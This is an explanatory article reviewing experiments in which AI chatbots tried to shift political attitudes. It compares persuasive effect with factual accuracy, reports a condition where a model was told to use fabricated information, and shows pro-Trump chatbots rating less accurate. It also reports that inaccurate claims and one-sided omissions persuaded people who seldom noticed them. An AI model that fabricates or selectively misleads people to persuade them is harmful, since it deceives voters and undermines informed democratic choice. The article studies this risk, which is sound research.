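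Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one explanation for inaccurate claims, which is that a persuader who needs a huge number of facts runs out of good ones and uses worse ones. If so, claims should become less accurate as a conversation goes on. But in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 5.6 points on a 0–100 scale with each message, although those conversations were probably too short to exhaust a model's supply of facts.

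Other changes to the persuader in the 2025 experiments also affected persuasion and accuracy:

| Change to the persuader | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model choosing among an open model's replies | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning an open model on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
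| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

In the top two rows, persuasion rises as accuracy falls. Fine-tuning made the open models more accurate without making them detectably less persuasive, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

### Do false claims persuade better?

False claims might persuade better than true ones, because a persuader who ignores the truth can say whatever sounds most convincing. Alternatively, a model that makes more claims may be more persuasive and also make more mistakes, without the mistakes adding to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly (last row of the table) by comparing the standard information prompt with one that told the model to use fabricated information. Fabrication added no detectable persuasion. The p-value of 0.157 implies an interval from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, which rules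 out all but a tiny gain.

This supports the idea that false claims are a by-product, but the test was weak because the instruction barely changed the share of inaccurate claims. The 2.5 per cent change amounts to half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if a false claim added 0.6 points, twice the estimated 0.30 points for an average claim, swapping half a true claim for half a false one would add only 0.15 points, which the experiment could not have detected.

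The researchers also related attitude change in each condition to the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three studies.

The 2026 experiments addressed the opposite possibility, that only true claims persuade. Across 13 conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better (R² of 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). If false claims had no effect, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Coding errors could explain some of the gap, because the count of accurate claims includes mistakes by both the claim counter and the fact-checking model, and random errors weaken a predictor. But the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about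 equally associated with persuasive effect.

Participants seldom noticed when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and so explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in their suspicions. This is unsurprising, since the chats typically lasted 14 minutes and an invented percentage looks much like a real one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, so a high learning rating does not show that a participant learned anything true.

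### Accuracy on the left and right

In the election experiments, accuracy depended on which candidate the chatbot supported. Lin and colleagues had a search-enabled Perplexity model rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| United States | Pro-Trump chatbot 22.5 points below pro-Harris |
| Canada | Pro-Poilievre chatbot about 3 to 5 points below pro-Carney |
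| Poland | Pro-Nawrocki chatbot about 6 points below pro-Trzaskowski |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | No significant difference between the two sides |

In all three elections, the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate was less accurate. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Lin and colleagues also asked 12 other models to write a first reply to 400 of the American participants, and the pro-Trump replies were again less accurate than the pro-Harris ones.

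The gap could also reflect bias in the model that rated accuracy. To check this, the researchers had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.79, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other's at 0.62. A politically balanced group of 801 laypeople also tended to agree with the model's ratings of each of 80 statements from the American experiment. This is weaker evidence because they saw the model's ratings before judging them and may have deferred to the model.

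The ratings also measure more than factual error. The rating model gave a score of 0 to one passage praising Harris and one praising Trump, partly for bias. Some of the American gap may therefore be a difference in tone or balance.

The less accurate chatbot was not clearly less persuasive. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1), and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3). The candidates differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy, but it fits the finding that inaccurate claims still persuade.

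### Three explanations for the effect of more claims

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why conversations with more claims persuade more, and say their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little persuasion. More claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular participant. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

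The idea that each claim adds a little fits what political scientists call a quasi-Bayesian view of persuasion. On this view, people treat new information as evidence and move in the direction it supports, and they move less if they already know a lot. A simple version is:

shift = (s − a) × n / (n + k)

Here a is the participant's starting attitude, s is the attitude that the claims alone would justify, n is the number of claims, and k is her existing knowledge, expressed as an equivalent number of claims. Suppose a is 40, s is 70 and k is 20. Ten claims would move her by 10 points and forty by 20. If she knew twice as much, so that k was 40, ten claims would move her by 6 points and forty by 15.

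The 2026 results match this pattern. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. It was also larger among those who initially agreed less with the persuader's position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 at the 75th), though those who already agreed had less room to move. Of the participants who began opposed to the AI's position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. Theories of politically motivated reasoning, in which people resist facts that threaten their side, imply that opponents should be harder to move than this.

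If instead one claim does most of the work, most of the others are wasted. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being the kind that would change a given participant's mind. The chance that a conversation with n claims includes at least one is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 46 per cent for the capped AI's 12 claims and 85 per cent for the unrestricted AI's 37. The explanation holds only if different claims persuade different people, so a persuader who knew what mattered to each person should be much more persuasive. In 2025, personalization added only 0.43 points, which counts against this explanation. But a model that knows someone's age, party and reasons may still misjudge which claim would persuade them.

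The idea that people respond to the number of claims itself comes from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. According to the theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on surface cues, such as the number of arguments or whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Information can therefore persuade either because people think it through or because it serves as a surface cue.

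The existing results don't settle which of these happens. People who know little about an issue are less able to judge arguments, so the Elaboration Likelihood Model can also explain why the AI had a larger lead among them. The similar effects of accurate and inaccurate claims don't show that people weren't thinking, because someone who reasons carefully from a false statistic will also reach the wrong conclusion. The shape of the relationship doesn't help either, since both formulas predict that the thirtieth claim adds less than the third.

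### An experiment to separate them

A researcher could separate the explanations by varying both which claims participants receive and how many. Suppose participants discuss a congestion charge with a chatbot that draws on a prepared list of true claims. They first rank their concerns, such as cost, air quality and local shops. The researcher then randomly assigns them to one of four versions of the chatbot, which all write replies of the same length at the same speed, adding neutral text where needed.

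The table gives each explanation's prediction, assuming that 5 substantial claims move people by 6 points and 40 move them by 14.

| Claims in the conversation | If each claim adds a little | If one claim does most of the work | If the number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 substantial claims chosen at random | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 substantial claims | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 substantial claims about the participant's main concerns | About 6 | Close to 14 | About 6 |
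| 5 random substantial claims and 35 trivial ones | Slightly above 6 | About 6 | Close to 14 |

A trivial claim might be the date the council published its report. A model coder would probably count it because it is checkable, but it gives nobody a reason to support the charge. If final attitudes vary by about 20 points among people with the same starting attitude, 500 participants per version would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points for each comparison, which is enough to tell 6 points from 14. If more than one explanation is partly right, the results would fall between these values.

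The researcher could also tell a random half of the participants that the charge might soon apply where they live. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people with more at stake think harder about the arguments, so the trivial claims should persuade them less than they persuade the others. Making half of the 40 substantial claims false would test the effect of truth much more strongly than the 2025 fabrication arm did, but the researcher would have to correct the false claims afterwards.

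### What remained months later

The Elaboration Likelihood Model also predicts that attitude changes made without much thought will fade sooner, so the 2026 follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues is relevant to how the claims persuaded people.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
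| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

At follow-up, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had, which counts against shallow processing, but the evidence is imprecise. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals for the share kept run from 3 to 26 per cent for the AI and from 0 to 26 per cent for the human persuaders. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they found no difference in return rates between participants who had talked with AI and those who had talked with people.

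The comparison also shows only whether the AI's effect was shallower than the human persuaders' effect. Participants in both groups lost most of the effect, so both groups may have changed their minds without much thought. But fading doesn't prove shallow processing, because people who think carefully also forget what they heard and hear opposing arguments.

Earlier studies suggest that most of the fading happens early. In 2025, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1 per cent would remain after five months, but the 2026 figure was 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but a small part of the change seems to last. Participants who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

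A more specific test would compare the unrestricted AI with the capped one. If the unrestricted AI's initial 4.2-point advantage came from the number of claims acting as a cue, that advantage should fade faster than the rest of the effect.

### Facts, manipulation and being informed

People often distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the persuader offers reasons that the listener can assess, or gets around her judgement through pressure or deceit. A high information density does not show that a conversation meets this standard, because the claims may be false and the listener usually cannot tell. A conversation full of facts can still seem legitimate, especially compared with one that relies on guilt or fear.

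David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, says in an AIhub article that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot arguing against a congestion charge could name three shops that closed after another city introduced one and leave out the twenty that opened.

In the American election experiment, a pro-Trump chatbot told a participant that Trump had made explicit commitments to protect Social Security and Medicare. The rating model gave the passage 75 out of 100, with the explanation that it was accurate about his recent statements but left out his earlier openness to cuts. The passage would have counted as accurate under the cut-off that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025.

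Coding the transcript for manipulative cues would not catch this either, because a calm list of one-sided statistics contains none of the cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for. If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument, even forty true and relevant claims could make a weak case look strong to someone who doesn't weigh them.

According to Science News, Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, writes that politically biased but persuasive fabrications by AI are a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic government. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

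Informative AI could also leave people better informed. Even in the most persuasive 2025 conversations, most claims were accurate, and participants received about three times as many accurate claims as in an average conversation. The Massachusetts chatbots had a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100 and still produced some of the largest effects in the election studies, so a persuader can change minds without sacrificing accuracy. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson that "civility and facts still matter", at least when AI delivers them.

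Hackenburg and colleagues say that the benefit depends on what AI persuasion replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a chatbot that makes some errors could still be an improvement. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People must also be able to absorb the information, and a rapid stream of claims may prevent them from working out which ones matter.

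Researchers could test whether participants become better informed by comparing their knowledge before and after the conversation, with questions on facts that favour each side. A chatbot that informs people should raise their scores on both sets of questions, while one that persuades by selecting facts would raise scores only on those that support the side it argues for.
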